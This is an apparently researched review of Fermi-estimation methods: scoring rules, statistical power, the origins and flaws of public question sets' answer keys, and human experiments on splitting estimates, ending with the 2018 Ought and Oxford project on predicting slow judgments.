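A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Kalyan and colleagues tried giving the same answer to every REALFP question, using constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. The best constant, 1,000, scored 0.22 on average. A small neural network that turned the wording of a question into a number scored 0.32. The language model they had trained to answer directly from the question scored at most 0.13, lower than the best constant.

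The baseline score from guessing a constant depends on the collection. The middle half of the 529 usable REALFP answers runs from about 60 to 40 million, so no constant can be close to most of them. If every answer in a set lay between 100 and 10,000, the constant 1,000 would score at least 0.67. A score of 0.6 would therefore be impressive on REALFP but worse than guessing 1,000 every time on the narrower set. To measure the gain from decomposition, experimenters also need the direct estimate as a second baseline.

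### Good scores from bad trees

A score well above the baseline doesn't show that the tree is right. The model that divided where it should have multiplied, and so estimated that a book has a million punctuation marks instead of 15,000, still scored 0.39. Kalyan and colleagues also checked whether the model's program would run and whether it used the right facts from the list provided. It got full marks on both checks, though the operation was wrong and one of the necessary sub-questions was missing.

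The constant answer of 1,000 would have scored 0.61 on this question. If the model had divided 5,000 by the correct three marks per sentence, it would have scored 0.68, even though the result would give the book more sentences than punctuation marks, which makes no sense. In general, dividing by a factor k instead of multiplying by it puts the answer off by a factor of k², so the mistake barely lowers the score when k is close to 1.

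A subtler problem is that a mistake can improve the score, as it does in a worked example in Abrams. The example estimates the number of fish in the sea by assuming that most live in the top 10 metres of water, which gives a volume of 3.5 × 10¹⁵ cubic metres. It then assumes that fish are 20 metres apart and gives each one 1,000 cubic metres, although a cube 20 metres on a side holds 8,000. The result is about 3 trillion fish, which scores 0.97 on the fp-score against the 3.7 trillion mentioned in the film *Finding Nemo*. Correcting the mistake lowers the estimate to 440 billion and the score to 0.69. Abrams acknowledges that the match with the film is "somewhat accidental", and the film is not a reliable source for the number of fish, but an experimenter who looked only at the score would have preferred the version with the mistake.

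### Scoring the sub-answers

One remedy is to score the steps as well. Abrams recommends that organisers ask for them as separate questions before the main one, so that teams earn partial credit. For the fish, the accepted exponents are 8 for the area of the oceans in square kilometres, 15 for the inhabited volume in cubic metres and 12 for the number of fish. A team that gets everything right except the depth, which it puts at 1,000 metres, would answer 8, 17 and 14 and score 5, 1 and 1 points. If only the main question were asked, the team would score 1 point and the experimenter would learn nothing about the cause. Even with all three scores, the experimenter has to notice that the error in the volume caused the error in the number of fish.

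When a tree only multiplies, the experimenter can separate bad values from a bad structure:

structural error = log error of the final answer − sum of the leaves' log errors

In the punctuation example, the model's number of sentences matched the annotator's. If 0.005 was the model's value for punctuation marks per sentence, it was 600 times too low, a log error of −2.78. The final answer had a log error of 1.82, so the wrong operation then contributed 1.82 + 2.78 = 4.60 orders of magnitude. The final score looked tolerable because these two larger errors partly cancelled.

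This method needs reference answers for the leaves, and REALFP has them for only one tree per question. A tree that uses the marks on a page and the pages in a book needs different reference answers. The experimenter has to find new ones for each tree that participants invent, unless the tree is fixed in advance.

### Stated intervals

Workers can also give a range and say how confident they are that it contains the answer. Interval coverage is the share of these ranges that contain the reference answer. If someone gives 90 per cent intervals for 100 questions, about 90 of them should contain the answer. Much lower coverage suggests overconfidence or faulty reference answers. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues report that language models' 99 per cent intervals covered the answer only about 65 per cent of the time. Salikutluk and Jäkel found people overconfident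 too.

Coverage is easy to manipulate. A worker could give absurdly wide ranges for nine questions and an absurdly narrow one for the tenth, and achieve perfect 90 per cent coverage without knowing anything. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range:

Winkler score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the reference answer

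Here α is the chance of a miss that the worker claims to accept, so it is 0.1 for a 90 per cent interval. The distance is zero if the range contains the reference answer, and lower scores are better. Suppose the reference answer is 350 piano tuners and the experimenter measures width and distance in orders of magnitude. A range of 50 to 500 has a width of 1 and scores 1. A range of 100 to 200 has a width of only 0.30 but misses by 0.24, which is multiplied by 20, for a total score of 5.2. With this penalty, workers do best by giving the range they believe in, with a 5 per cent chance of a miss on each side.

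An overseer can use the ranges before anyone knows the answer. A leaf with a range of 3 orders of magnitude is the obvious one to split further or look up. This works only if workers give their widest ranges where their errors are largest, which an experiment can check by comparing range widths with errors.

### How many questions an experiment needs

The number of questions an experiment needs depends on how much the gain varies between questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič give a figure for this variation in their comparison of two ways of prompting small teams of language models on the same 529 questions. The average difference in absolute log error, capped at 5 orders of magnitude, was −0.104, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.196 to −0.015.

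That interval is 0.181 wide. A 95 per cent interval spans 3.92 standard errors, 1.96 in each direction, so the standard error is 0.181 ÷ 3.92 = 0.046. Multiplying this by √529 = 23 gives a standard deviation of about 1.06 OOM for the difference on a single question, which is ten times the average gain.

Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of questions is:

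n = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ gain)²

To detect a gain of 0.1 OOM, an experiment needs (2.8 × 1.06 ÷ 0.1)², or about 880 questions. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power.

| True gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 OOM | 55 |
| 0.2 OOM | 220 |
| 0.1 OOM | 880 |
| 0.05 OOM | 3,520 |

REALFP has 928 questions, barely enough to detect a gain of 0.1 OOM. An experiment with 20 questions would have 80 per cent power only for gains of 0.66 OOM or more, so a null result would be weak evidence that splitting doesn't help.

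The standard deviation comes from one set of models and could be quite different for people. Researchers who test several methods also need more questions, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With six tests and the simplest correction, which divides the 5 per cent by six, the number of questions needed rises from 880 to about 1,360. Asking more people the same 20 questions is a poor substitute, because it gives a more precise result only for those questions, which may split unusually well.

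### Graded or right-or-wrong

Instead of using a graded score, a scorer can count an answer as right if it is close enough. Fortuna and Bertalanič also report results this way, with a limit of 0.5 OOM, or about a factor of 3. This method is easy to explain, and one wildly wrong answer can't distort the average. It also gives less credit for luck, since the constant answer of 1,000 counts as right only if the reference answer is between about 320 and 3,200.

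Scoring answers as right or wrong discards most of the information. If splitting a question reduces an error from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 5, the answer is scored as wrong both times. Suppose direct estimates have a typical error of 1 order of magnitude, splitting lowers the average absolute error by 0.1 orders of magnitude, and all the errors are independent and follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale. A graded comparison then needs about 500 questions for 80 per cent power, while a right-or-wrong comparison needs about 1,540. Heavy tails would narrow the gap, since they add noise to a graded score but don't affect a count of right answers. For collections the size of REALFP, a capped log error is still the better main measure. The share of answers within a factor of 3 is also worth reporting, particularly if that is close enough for a decision someone has to make.

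## The public question sets and where their answers come from

In the piano tuner example, the choice of reference answer determined which estimate looked best. An experimenter therefore needs to know where a public question set's answers came from before using it.

### Three kinds of reference answer

Some reference answers come from a measurement or an official count, such as the result of an election. Others are calculated from recorded quantities. The number of miles in a light-year, for example, is the speed of light multiplied by the length of a year. The rest are other people's estimates. Only the first two kinds are ground truth in the ordinary sense.

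Competitions are fairly open about using estimates. In the University of Liverpool's quiz, the judge decides the answer to any question that requires a guess, and is "always right, even when he's wrong". In Science Olympiad's guide for teachers, Abrams advises question writers to search the web for data that support their answers. He estimated American rice consumption in 2001 at 6 billion pounds by multiplying 300 million people by 20 pounds each, while government data gave 5.2 billion. For the number of fish in the sea, he searched the web for someone else's solution and found none, so he could compare his estimate only with the figure from *Finding Nemo*.

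Estimated answers are a particular problem for experiments on decomposition, because whoever wrote the answer key probably split the question too. Participants who split it in the usual way will tend to make the same assumptions and come close to the key even if it is wrong. Suppose split estimates, direct estimates and the key are all typically off by 0.60 orders of magnitude (OOM). If the errors in the split estimates correlate at 0.5 with those in the key, and the errors in the direct estimates don't correlate with them at all, the split estimates will appear to be off by 0.60 OOM and the direct ones by 0.85. The experimenter would report that decomposition improved accuracy by 0.25 OOM, even though the two methods are equally accurate.

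### Collections that rely on estimates

Kalyan and colleagues collected the 928 questions in REALFP, and their answers, from quizzes, olympiads and web pages, including a Reddit forum on estimation. They assigned 185 questions to training, 185 to validation (tuning a model before its final test) and 558 to testing. Each entry has a question, an answer in metric units, supporting facts and one program, but doesn't show whether anyone measured the answer. A typical program has two sub-questions, but 176 questions need more, up to ten.

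The answers came from the original sources, and expert annotators then added the facts and wrote programs that produce those answers, so the programs don't check the answers independently. An annotator working backwards from 65,016 litres of water a week could have given the school 516 students simply to make the numbers fit. The leaf values are therefore weaker evidence than the answer key's precision suggests, which matters when using them to separate structural errors from wrong values. Kalyan and colleagues also warn of a strong American bias in culture and vocabulary, so participants from elsewhere may do badly for reasons unrelated to how well they split questions.

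The open Science Olympiad collection is larger and began as a student's study aid. In May 2023, landy8697 released about 1,200 questions from public tests (*Fermi Questions Practice Website*, 2023). There were 2,500 by July, and the host site, *SciOly Fermi Practice*, now advertises more than 4,000. Each answer is a single exponent of ten, so 6 means roughly a million, with no steps or supporting facts. Epstein and colleagues drew 500 questions for training and 500 for testing from this collection.

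The site has a form for submitting corrections, and one of the examples that Epstein and colleagues print seems to have the wrong answer. The question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the exponent in the key is 13. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres, and a penny in a square grid takes up 3.6 square centimetres, so the answer is about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and the exponent should be 14. A team that answered 14 would lose two of its five points.

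### Collections that calculate their answers

SYNTHFP has 10,000 questions, 8,000 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. Kalyan and colleagues generated them from 12 templates and a database of about 500 objects taken from the website The Measure of Things. Each template has its own formula. For "How many x fit in y?", the formula divides the volume of y by the volume of x. In about half the questions, the solution takes an extra step through another object, for example by giving the area of Indianapolis as a multiple of the area of Nauru. Every question therefore comes with a known tree and leaf values.

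The formulas can still give inaccurate answers. A measuring cup holds 237 millilitres and a marble 16 millimetres across has a volume of 2.14 millilitres, so the formula gives about 110 marbles. *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 62 from three measurements by hand. The formula ignores the gaps between the marbles. It also implies that the ratio of M&Ms to marbles is the same in every container, but the measured ratio ranges from 3.4 in the cup to 4.3 in an Altoids tin. Another SYNTHFP template calculates how long food takes to digest by dividing its calories by 65, so all of its answers depend on that one assumed rate.

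A newer set, *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), contains 178 statistics calculated from records of real people and companies. Of these, 74 come from NHANES (an American health survey), 61 from PitchBook (a company finance database) and 43 from Glassdoor job postings. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. All but 19 of the statistics apply to a group defined by one to three randomly chosen conditions, so it is unlikely that anyone has already published their answers.

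Participants in OpenEstimate give a probability distribution instead of a single number. Renda and colleagues compare the error with that of an estimate from five randomly chosen records from the same group, a baseline that language models roughly matched. This format is useful for testing whether workers know how uncertain they are, but most of the questions are probably a poor test of splitting. Average weights and cholesterol levels don't vary by orders of magnitude, so direct guesses can't be far off. The natural method is also to adjust the average for all adults, which doesn't require a tree of separate factors. The questions about company funding look more promising because those amounts vary much more.

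### Collections with measured or counted answers

Chuang and colleagues published three small sets. MARBLES has 15 questions about how many marbles, M&Ms or quarters fit into five containers, all measured by hand. FUTURE has 15 questions about quantities such as Ford's sales in the second quarter of 2024, with answers from websites the researchers considered credible. ELECPRED covers Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state and Washington, D.C., with answers from the official results.

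FUTURE has sound answers but is not a good test of decomposition, because each question includes the figure for an earlier period. For example, Ford sold 531,662 vehicles in the second quarter of 2023 and 536,050 a year later. Repeating the earlier figure every time would give an average error of 8.5 per cent and would never be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The best language models in the study had an average error of 8 per cent. ELECPRED has a similar problem, since a guess of 48 per cent for every state is always within a factor of 2.

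MARBLES leaves more room for improvement. Its answers range from 13 to 382, though a constant guess of 70 would still get an fp-score of at least 0.75 on every question. The questions also overlap, so someone who misjudges the size of the cup will probably get three answers wrong. Chuang and colleagues collected estimates from 230 students, which is useful for studies with human participants. After they excluded people unfamiliar with the objects, they had an average of 65 estimates per question.

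### An audit of the REALFP answers

Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for errors in the REALFP key by comparing it with estimates from their 15 language models. They flagged a question if the estimates agreed with one another (the middle half spanned no more than 1 OOM) but differed from the key by at least 1.5 OOM, a factor of about 32.

Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of 529 questions, or 5.5 per cent. They could independently check the value for only four of these, and in all four the models were right. Most of the others were ill-posed, meaning that they didn't give enough information to have one right answer. For example, one question asked how much water "a school" uses each week, which could differ by a factor of 50 between a village school and a large city school. Removing all 29 questions lowered the models' median error only from 1.86 to 1.78 orders of magnitude. Fortuna and Bertalanič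 concluded that errors in the answer key were not the main reason why different models were wrong on the same questions.

This method misses errors smaller than a factor of 32, so a key that gave 34 piano tuners instead of 350 would pass. It also can't flag questions on which the models' estimates are widely scattered, and those may be the questions where the author of the key had to guess most. If the models learned the same mistaken figure that the author used, their estimates will match the key and the method will miss the error. The audit also didn't cover the training and validation questions or the leaf values in the programs.

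The method can raise false alarms too. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so they could agree and still be wrong. The four checked answers are weak evidence against this, because answers that researchers can check have often been published, so the models are more likely to have learned them. The true share of bad answers could therefore be higher or lower than 5.5 per cent.

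An experimenter could better estimate how many bad answers the audit missed by checking a random sample of the questions it did not flag. If she checked 60 and all had good answers, she could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the unflagged questions had bad ones. Finding independent values for 60 Fermi problems would be difficult, though, and she couldn't skip the questions that are hard to check, because their answers are the most likely to be wrong.

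### How the Science Olympiad key rounds

To calculate a log error from the Science Olympiad key, a researcher has to turn each exponent back into a number. The obvious choice is to turn 6 into 1,000,000, as Fortuna and Bertalanič did. They assumed that the people who wrote the key had dropped the coefficient, so that 9.9 million would also become 6. On that assumption, a perfect estimate can appear up to one order of magnitude too high, but never too low.

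Science Olympiad's 2024 rules and its 2021 rules for North Carolina both round an answer up to the next power of ten when its leading digit is 5 or more. Its policy on significant figures makes an exception for Fermi questions, which always round up at 5, while other events round to an even digit. The practice site also rounds up at 5, so 5,000 gets an exponent of 4. An exponent of 6 therefore covers everything from 500,000 to just under 5 million.

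| Rounding rule | Values that become 6 | Apparent log error of a perfect estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the coefficient | 1 million to 10 million | 0 to 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Round up from 5 (Science Olympiad) | 500,000 to 5 million | −0.30 to 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Round the logarithm (University of Liverpool) | 316,000 to 3.16 million | −0.50 to 0.50 | 0 |

Under the official rule, a perfect estimate can appear too high or too low, but on average it appears too high by about 0.20 orders of magnitude, less than half the bias that dropping the coefficient would cause. These averages assume that the true values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Some answers may not follow the rule, since many different people wrote the tests.

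The rounding also affects right-or-wrong scores. If the true value is 4 million, the key gives an exponent of 6, so the reference answer becomes 1 million. A perfect estimate is then off by 0.60 OOM and counts as wrong under Fortuna and Bertalanič's limit of 0.5 OOM. This happens whenever the true coefficient is between about 3.2 and 5, which is about 20 per cent of the time.

When an experimenter compares two methods on the same question, subtracting their signed errors cancels the offset, but subtracting their absolute errors doesn't always do so. Suppose the true value is 4 million, the reference answer is 1 million, the split estimate is exactly right and the direct estimate is 1 million. The direct estimate then appears perfect and the split estimate appears to be off by 0.60 OOM. Changing the reference answer to 1.6 million, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, removes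 the average offset, but the direct estimate still scores better in this case.

A fairer method is to treat every estimate from 500,000 to just under 5 million as correct, and to measure the error of any other estimate from the nearer end of that range. The two estimates then tie. This scoring is less precise, but the answer key never had enough information to distinguish them.

### Choosing a collection

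None of these collections combines measured answers, a wide range of magnitudes and hundreds of questions, so which one to use depends on what the experiment is testing.

| Question for the experiment | Most suitable collection | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Can workers carry out a tree that someone gives them? | SYNTHFP | Only 12 templates |
| Can workers design a good tree themselves? | REALFP, without the ill-posed questions | Many doubtful answers |
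| Does a method produce a small average gain? | Science Olympiad | Exponents only |
| Does a procedure work with human participants? | MARBLES | Only 15 questions |
| Do workers know how uncertain they are? | OpenEstimate | Little to split |

The Science Olympiad collection has enough questions to detect a gain of about 0.05 orders of magnitude, if gains vary between questions as much as they did in Fortuna and Bertalanič's comparison. But if the people who wrote the answer key split the questions in the same way as the participants, a sample that large would only give a more precise estimate of a false gain.

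A smaller set with better answers would be more useful for testing whether splitting brings estimates closer to the truth. An experimenter could keep the REALFP questions for which she can find an official count or make a measurement, and replace the original answers with those figures before anyone starts estimating. If the true gain is 0.4 OOM, about 55 questions would be enough. She could also write new questions from recent statistics, which would be harder for participants to look up and less likely to appear in a language model's training data.

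## Whether splitting an estimate helps people

Psychologists have compared split estimates with direct ones since the 1970s, usually using a handful of questions with answers from almanacs. In most of these experiments, the researchers split the question and participants only estimated the parts. Factored cognition depends on people finding good splits themselves as well as on a given split improving their answers, and these experiments test only the latter. Only experiments in which participants make their own splits can test whether they find good ones.

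### Trees that come with the question

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, divided 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in half. One group answered three to five questions directly, and the other answered sub-questions about the same quantities. For the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970, the sub-questions covered the population, family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used and the share of film that was colour. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the sub-questions without knowing the answers.

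They scored each estimate by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. The absolute log error is the base-10 logarithm of this ratio. The table gives the median error ratio for direct estimates, then for split estimates, with the decomposition gain in orders of magnitude (OOM) in brackets.

| Question (true value) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
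|---|---|---|---|
| US families (57 million) | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 (0.00) | 1.4 → 1.2 (0.07) |
| High-school dropouts (2.7 million) | 5.3 → 2.2 (0.38) | 5.4 → 2.3 (0.37) | 5.9 → 6.0 (−0.01) |
| Polaroid colour film (51 million packs) | 21.1 → 2.1 (1.00) | 10.2 → 7.0 (0.16) | 5.1 → 2.7 (0.28) |
| Tobacco production (1.8 billion pounds) | 103.2 → 2.1 (1.69) | 18.0 → 7.4 (0.39) | 9.0 → 5.7 (0.20) |
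| Postcards sent to a radio contest (66.5 million) | not asked | 831 → 148 (0.75) | 351 → 185 (0.28) |

Split estimates had the lower median error in 11 of the 13 comparisons, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. They also produced fewer large errors. Across all three groups, 64 per cent of direct estimates of tobacco production were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of split estimates. Splitting can help and still leave an answer far from the truth, as it did with the postcards. One leaf of that tree was the number of cards an average participant wrote out by hand, and few people would guess high enough.

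On the three questions that every group answered, the average gain was 1.03 OOM in Group 1, 0.31 in Group 2 and 0.16 in Group 3. The researchers told Group 3 to use the full 15 minutes, but told the other groups only that the task would take less than 15. Group 3's direct estimates of film and tobacco were much better, so some of the gain in the other groups may have come from students rushing their direct answers. The wording and order of the questions also differed between groups, so time may not fully explain the difference. But Group 3's results are the closest to a comparison of the two methods with equal resources, and they show only modest gains.

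### When a supplied tree makes estimates worse

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting an estimate helps only when the quantity is both very large and very uncertain. They tested ten questions on 280 people who had answered advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper, randomly assigning them either to estimate directly or to work through a supplied tree. The table lists the questions in order of how far off the direct estimates were. The error ratios are geometric means, so their logarithms are mean absolute log errors.

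| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct | Split | Gain in OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | −0.04 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 0.11 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | −0.98 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | −0.15 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | −0.27 |
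| Men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 0.24 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 0.10 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 0.82 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 1.70 |

Splitting helped on all five questions where direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 17 or more. It hurt on all three where they were off by a factor of about 5 to 10. The average gain was 0.67 orders of magnitude for the six quantities in the millions or billions, and the average loss was 0.30 orders of magnitude for the four smaller ones. Only five of the ten differences were statistically significant on their own: those for the coin, the immigrants, the area, the wheat and the car accidents.

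MacGregor and Armstrong describe the median result for the large quantities as "approximately a 20-fold improvement", but they got this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement by a factor of 3.4, or 0.53 OOM. The published gain for car accidents also looks too high. A quarter of the split estimates were below about 1.2 million, which is 20 times too low, and those answers alone would push the average error ratio above 2. The published quartiles allow a gain of at most about 1.5 OOM.

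The question about Argentine immigrants shows how a supplied tree can make estimates worse. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from 2,000 to 20,000, which includes the true figure of 2,800. The middle half of the split estimates ran from 4,000 to 550,000. The median answer for one leaf, the US population, was off by a factor of 2, which is far too small an error to explain the harm. The main problem was that people disagreed about each leaf as much as about the main question, so they were multiplying several uncertain numbers instead of making one uncertain estimate.

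### Large numbers and uncertain numbers

MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed a 1988 experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, which used 16 similar questions. For six quantities with more than seven digits, on which people disagreed widely, splitting cut the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0, a gain of 1.52 OOM. For five smaller quantities, on which people roughly agreed, splitting raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3, a loss of 0.11 OOM. These are errors in the average estimate of a whole group, so they don't show how much splitting helped a typical individual. MacGregor and Armstrong chose the cutoff between large and small quantities partly to get sets of similar size, and five of the 16 questions fell into neither set.

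In these experiments large quantities also tend to be uncertain, so it is hard to tell which property matters. Two questions had one property without the other. The number of American families is large, but students already knew it to within a factor of 1.4, and splitting barely improved their estimates. The number of bank failures is small, but people were very unsure of it, and splitting made their estimates worse. Splitting may therefore help only when a quantity is both large and uncertain, though two questions are not much evidence. Size is also an awkward criterion because it depends on the unit. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that the distance from New York to San Francisco becomes a much larger number in inches.

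More usefully, they also advise trying both methods on a small sample of people and comparing how widely the answers spread. If the direct estimates vary less than the split ones, they recommend the direct method. An overseer could do this without knowing the true answer. On their ten questions, choosing the method with the narrower middle half of answers would have picked the more accurate one nine times. The exception is the question about car accidents, where the direct estimates were fairly close together but far too low, with three-quarters of them below 1.5 million. Because it would have missed the gain from splitting that question, choosing by spread would have produced an average gain of 0.26 OOM, slightly less than the 0.28 from splitting every question.

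People's confidence is a poor guide to which method worked. Those who estimated directly expected 39 per cent of their answers to fall within 10 per cent of the truth, and 11 per cent did. Those given a supplied tree expected 33 per cent, and 9 per cent did. Splitting made people a little less overconfident, mainly because it made the task feel harder. In a 1993 study of accuracy and calibration, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin gave participants the US population and asked them to rate the parts separately. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, those participants, by contrast, found the parts easier to estimate than the whole.

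### Trees that people make themselves

The supplied trees came from academics who had time to choose leaves that people would know something about. In a small pilot, Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students split two questions themselves and gave another 11 ready-made trees. The students who made their own splits did worse on both questions, but with so few people the differences were not significant. In the main experiment, the students who answered directly could also have split the questions on paper, but few wrote down any calculations, so people may not think of splitting a question unless someone suggests it.

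The ten students in Salikutluk and Jäkel's study, who gave a gut feeling and then deliberated for eight minutes, had no tree to follow either. Salikutluk and Jäkel propose such guesstimates as a test-bed for deliberative judgement, so it makes sense that they left the approach to the participant. The study is limited as evidence about splitting because deliberation came with more time and a search engine, and no comparison group had both without being encouraged to reason the question through. Even if the students had improved dramatically, they could have done so by looking things up.

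A larger experiment used a looser definition of splitting. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 online workers to estimate properties of ten animals, such as lifespan and brain weight, and then to estimate them again. Before the second round, they told one randomly chosen group to think of two similar animals, estimate those, and use the results to revise the first answer. A control group could revise their answers but did not get these instructions.

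Averaging the two answers reduced the typical error in the similar-animals group by 2.6 per cent if people could see their first answer and by 3.9 per cent if they couldn't. That was significantly better than the control group, but most participants had a median improvement of zero. When Gomilsek and colleagues averaged only the middle 60 per cent of participants, the reductions fell to 0.3 and 1.0 per cent. Averaging a person's first answer with a stranger's was more often the better choice than averaging it with their own second answer.

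We can learn little about estimation trees from these results. A tiger's lifespan serves as a comparison for a lion's, not as a factor in it, so the errors combine quite differently from those in a product.

### Groups that split questions in a chatroom

The best evidence on splits that people make themselves comes from Joaquin Navajas's group in Buenos Aires. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) ran three online studies of what they call Collective Fermi Estimation. Participants answered eight questions alone, worked on four of them in a chatroom, with five minutes for each, and then answered all eight alone again.

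| Study | Participants | What differed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500, in 125 groups | How much each group chose to split | Correlation |
| 2 | 240, in 60 groups | Random instruction to split or to combine first guesses | Causal, for the instruction |
| 3 | 80 in 20 groups and 80 alone | Random assignment to a group or to working alone, all with instructions to split | Causal, for working in a group |

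In Study 1, ten trained raters scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on how much the group had split the question and, separately, on how much it had just pooled first guesses. Groups that split more had lower errors, but the correlation was only −0.20, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation. The groups that split more had not been more accurate beforehand, and longer conversations were not significantly more accurate. In a preprint from March 2026, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also allowed for differences between questions and found the same relationship. However, the groups chose whether to split, so those that split more may also have taken more care in other ways.

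Study 2 deals with that problem by assigning the method at random. A short video told half the groups to divide the question into smaller estimates and calculate the answer, without giving them a decomposition tree. It told the other half to share their first guesses and combine them however they liked. The groups that split the question had lower errors (p = 0.039), but the effect was small, at 0.26 standard deviations. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.61, so the effect is compatible with no benefit. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues measured error relative to the spread of answers to each question, so the result does not convert into orders of magnitude.

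The p-value also warrants caution. The test counts each conversation as independent, although the same four people held several of them. The comparison of errors covers 69 of the 89 rated conversations about pooled guesses and only 60 of the 90 in which groups had instructions to split. The researchers excluded estimates far from the median, and some of those may have come from bad trees.

MacGregor and Armstrong would not recommend splitting these questions. They included the number of episodes of *Friends* (236), the steps inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires (206) and the kilograms of ice cream an Argentine eats in a year (7), and the largest answer was 10,800. If the benefit in Study 2 is real, their rule about seven-digit numbers is too strict. But the comparison also differs, because the alternative to splitting was pooling four people's guesses rather than relying on one person's.

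### Why groups gained more than people working alone

All participants in Study 3 were told to split their estimates, and half of them wrote out their reasoning alone in a chatroom. The 2025 preprint *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* says the advantage arises in groups "rather than by individuals working alone". The published version makes the weaker claim that the benefits are larger in groups, which fits the data better. People working alone improved more on the questions they had worked through than on the others, by 0.17 units of normalised error. For people in groups, the difference was 0.45.

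The study did not include participants who worked alone or in groups without being told to split the estimate. The solo workers' improvement could therefore come from spending more time on those questions. The extra improvement in groups could come from hearing what three other people knew, which would help whether or not they split the estimate.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that group members correct one another's intermediate numbers. Phrases such as "too much" and "too little" were more common in groups than among solo workers, and people who had used or read more of them made smaller errors afterwards. This analysis was exploratory, and the same phrases did not predict accuracy in Study 1. Corrections can also make an estimate worse. In one conversation about the Obelisk, a participant suggested 20 floors with 10 steps each, for a total of 200, which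 is almost exactly right. Someone else thought 15 steps a floor more likely, which gives 300, and the group settled on 250.

### Experiments that isolate the workers

Factored cognition requires giving the leaves of one tree to different people who cannot see each other's work, and none of these experiments did that. In the experiments with supplied trees, participants worked alone, but each filled in every leaf. The chatrooms were even further from factored cognition, because everyone saw the whole tree and could argue about any part of it.

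For supplied trees, researchers could get a first answer from existing data. They could take each leaf from a different, randomly chosen participant, multiply the values, and compare the errors with those of trees that one person completed. Mixing people should help if each person tends to err in the same direction across leaves, and hurt if people usefully adjust one leaf to fit another.

Self-made trees need a new experiment, because the person who designs the tree also has to write sub-questions that a stranger can understand. Four conditions with the same total working time would be enough: direct estimates, supplied trees, self-made trees that one person completes, and self-made trees whose leaves go to strangers. Comparing supplied with self-made trees would show how much accuracy people lose by having to split the question themselves. Comparing the two kinds of self-made tree would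 show how much they lose when strangers answer the leaves in isolation, including the effect of having no one who might object that 10 steps a floor is too few.

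## The 2018 Ought and Oxford experiment with Fermi questions

Ought and researchers at the University of Oxford collected thousands of answers to Fermi questions to learn whether a machine-learning system, trained mostly on quick guesses, could predict what a person would conclude after several minutes of thought (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, 2018). They were not trying to test whether splitting a question improves the answer.

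### Why predict slow judgments

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and considered judgments are slow to collect. If it takes someone five hours to find the errors in a video lecture, collecting millions of such evaluations is impractical. A guess after 30 seconds often agrees with what the person would decide later. Evans and colleagues therefore thought that, for a fixed budget, training on a mixture of quick and slow judgments might work better than training on slow ones alone.

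Evans and colleagues were motivated partly by AI safety. One proposal is to build AI that makes each decision as a person would. They thought this promising only if the system imitates people's considered judgments rather than snap ones. A system that made thousands of such judgments a second might be more capable than any human, while people could still follow its reasoning.

The project was also linked to iterated amplification. In the first rounds of amplification, a person does nearly all the work, so the model's training step, called distillation, mostly teaches it to predict what a person concludes after careful thought. For this reason, Ought described early distillation as similar to the project's prediction task on its web page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

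Evans and colleagues chose two tasks, Fermi questions and judging whether politicians' statements were true. They gave four criteria that both tasks met:

- The general version of the task is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need something like general human intelligence to solve it.
- Quick guesses are informative about slow judgments, though some questions are too hard for a quick guess.
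- People can make progress by thinking or gathering evidence. For Fermi questions, they can break the problem into pieces and estimate each one.
- The true answer is available.

The last two criteria also matter for experiments on decomposition. But in this project the system had to predict each person's answer, including any mistakes, so the true answer was useful mainly for extra analyses.

### Three judgments on each question

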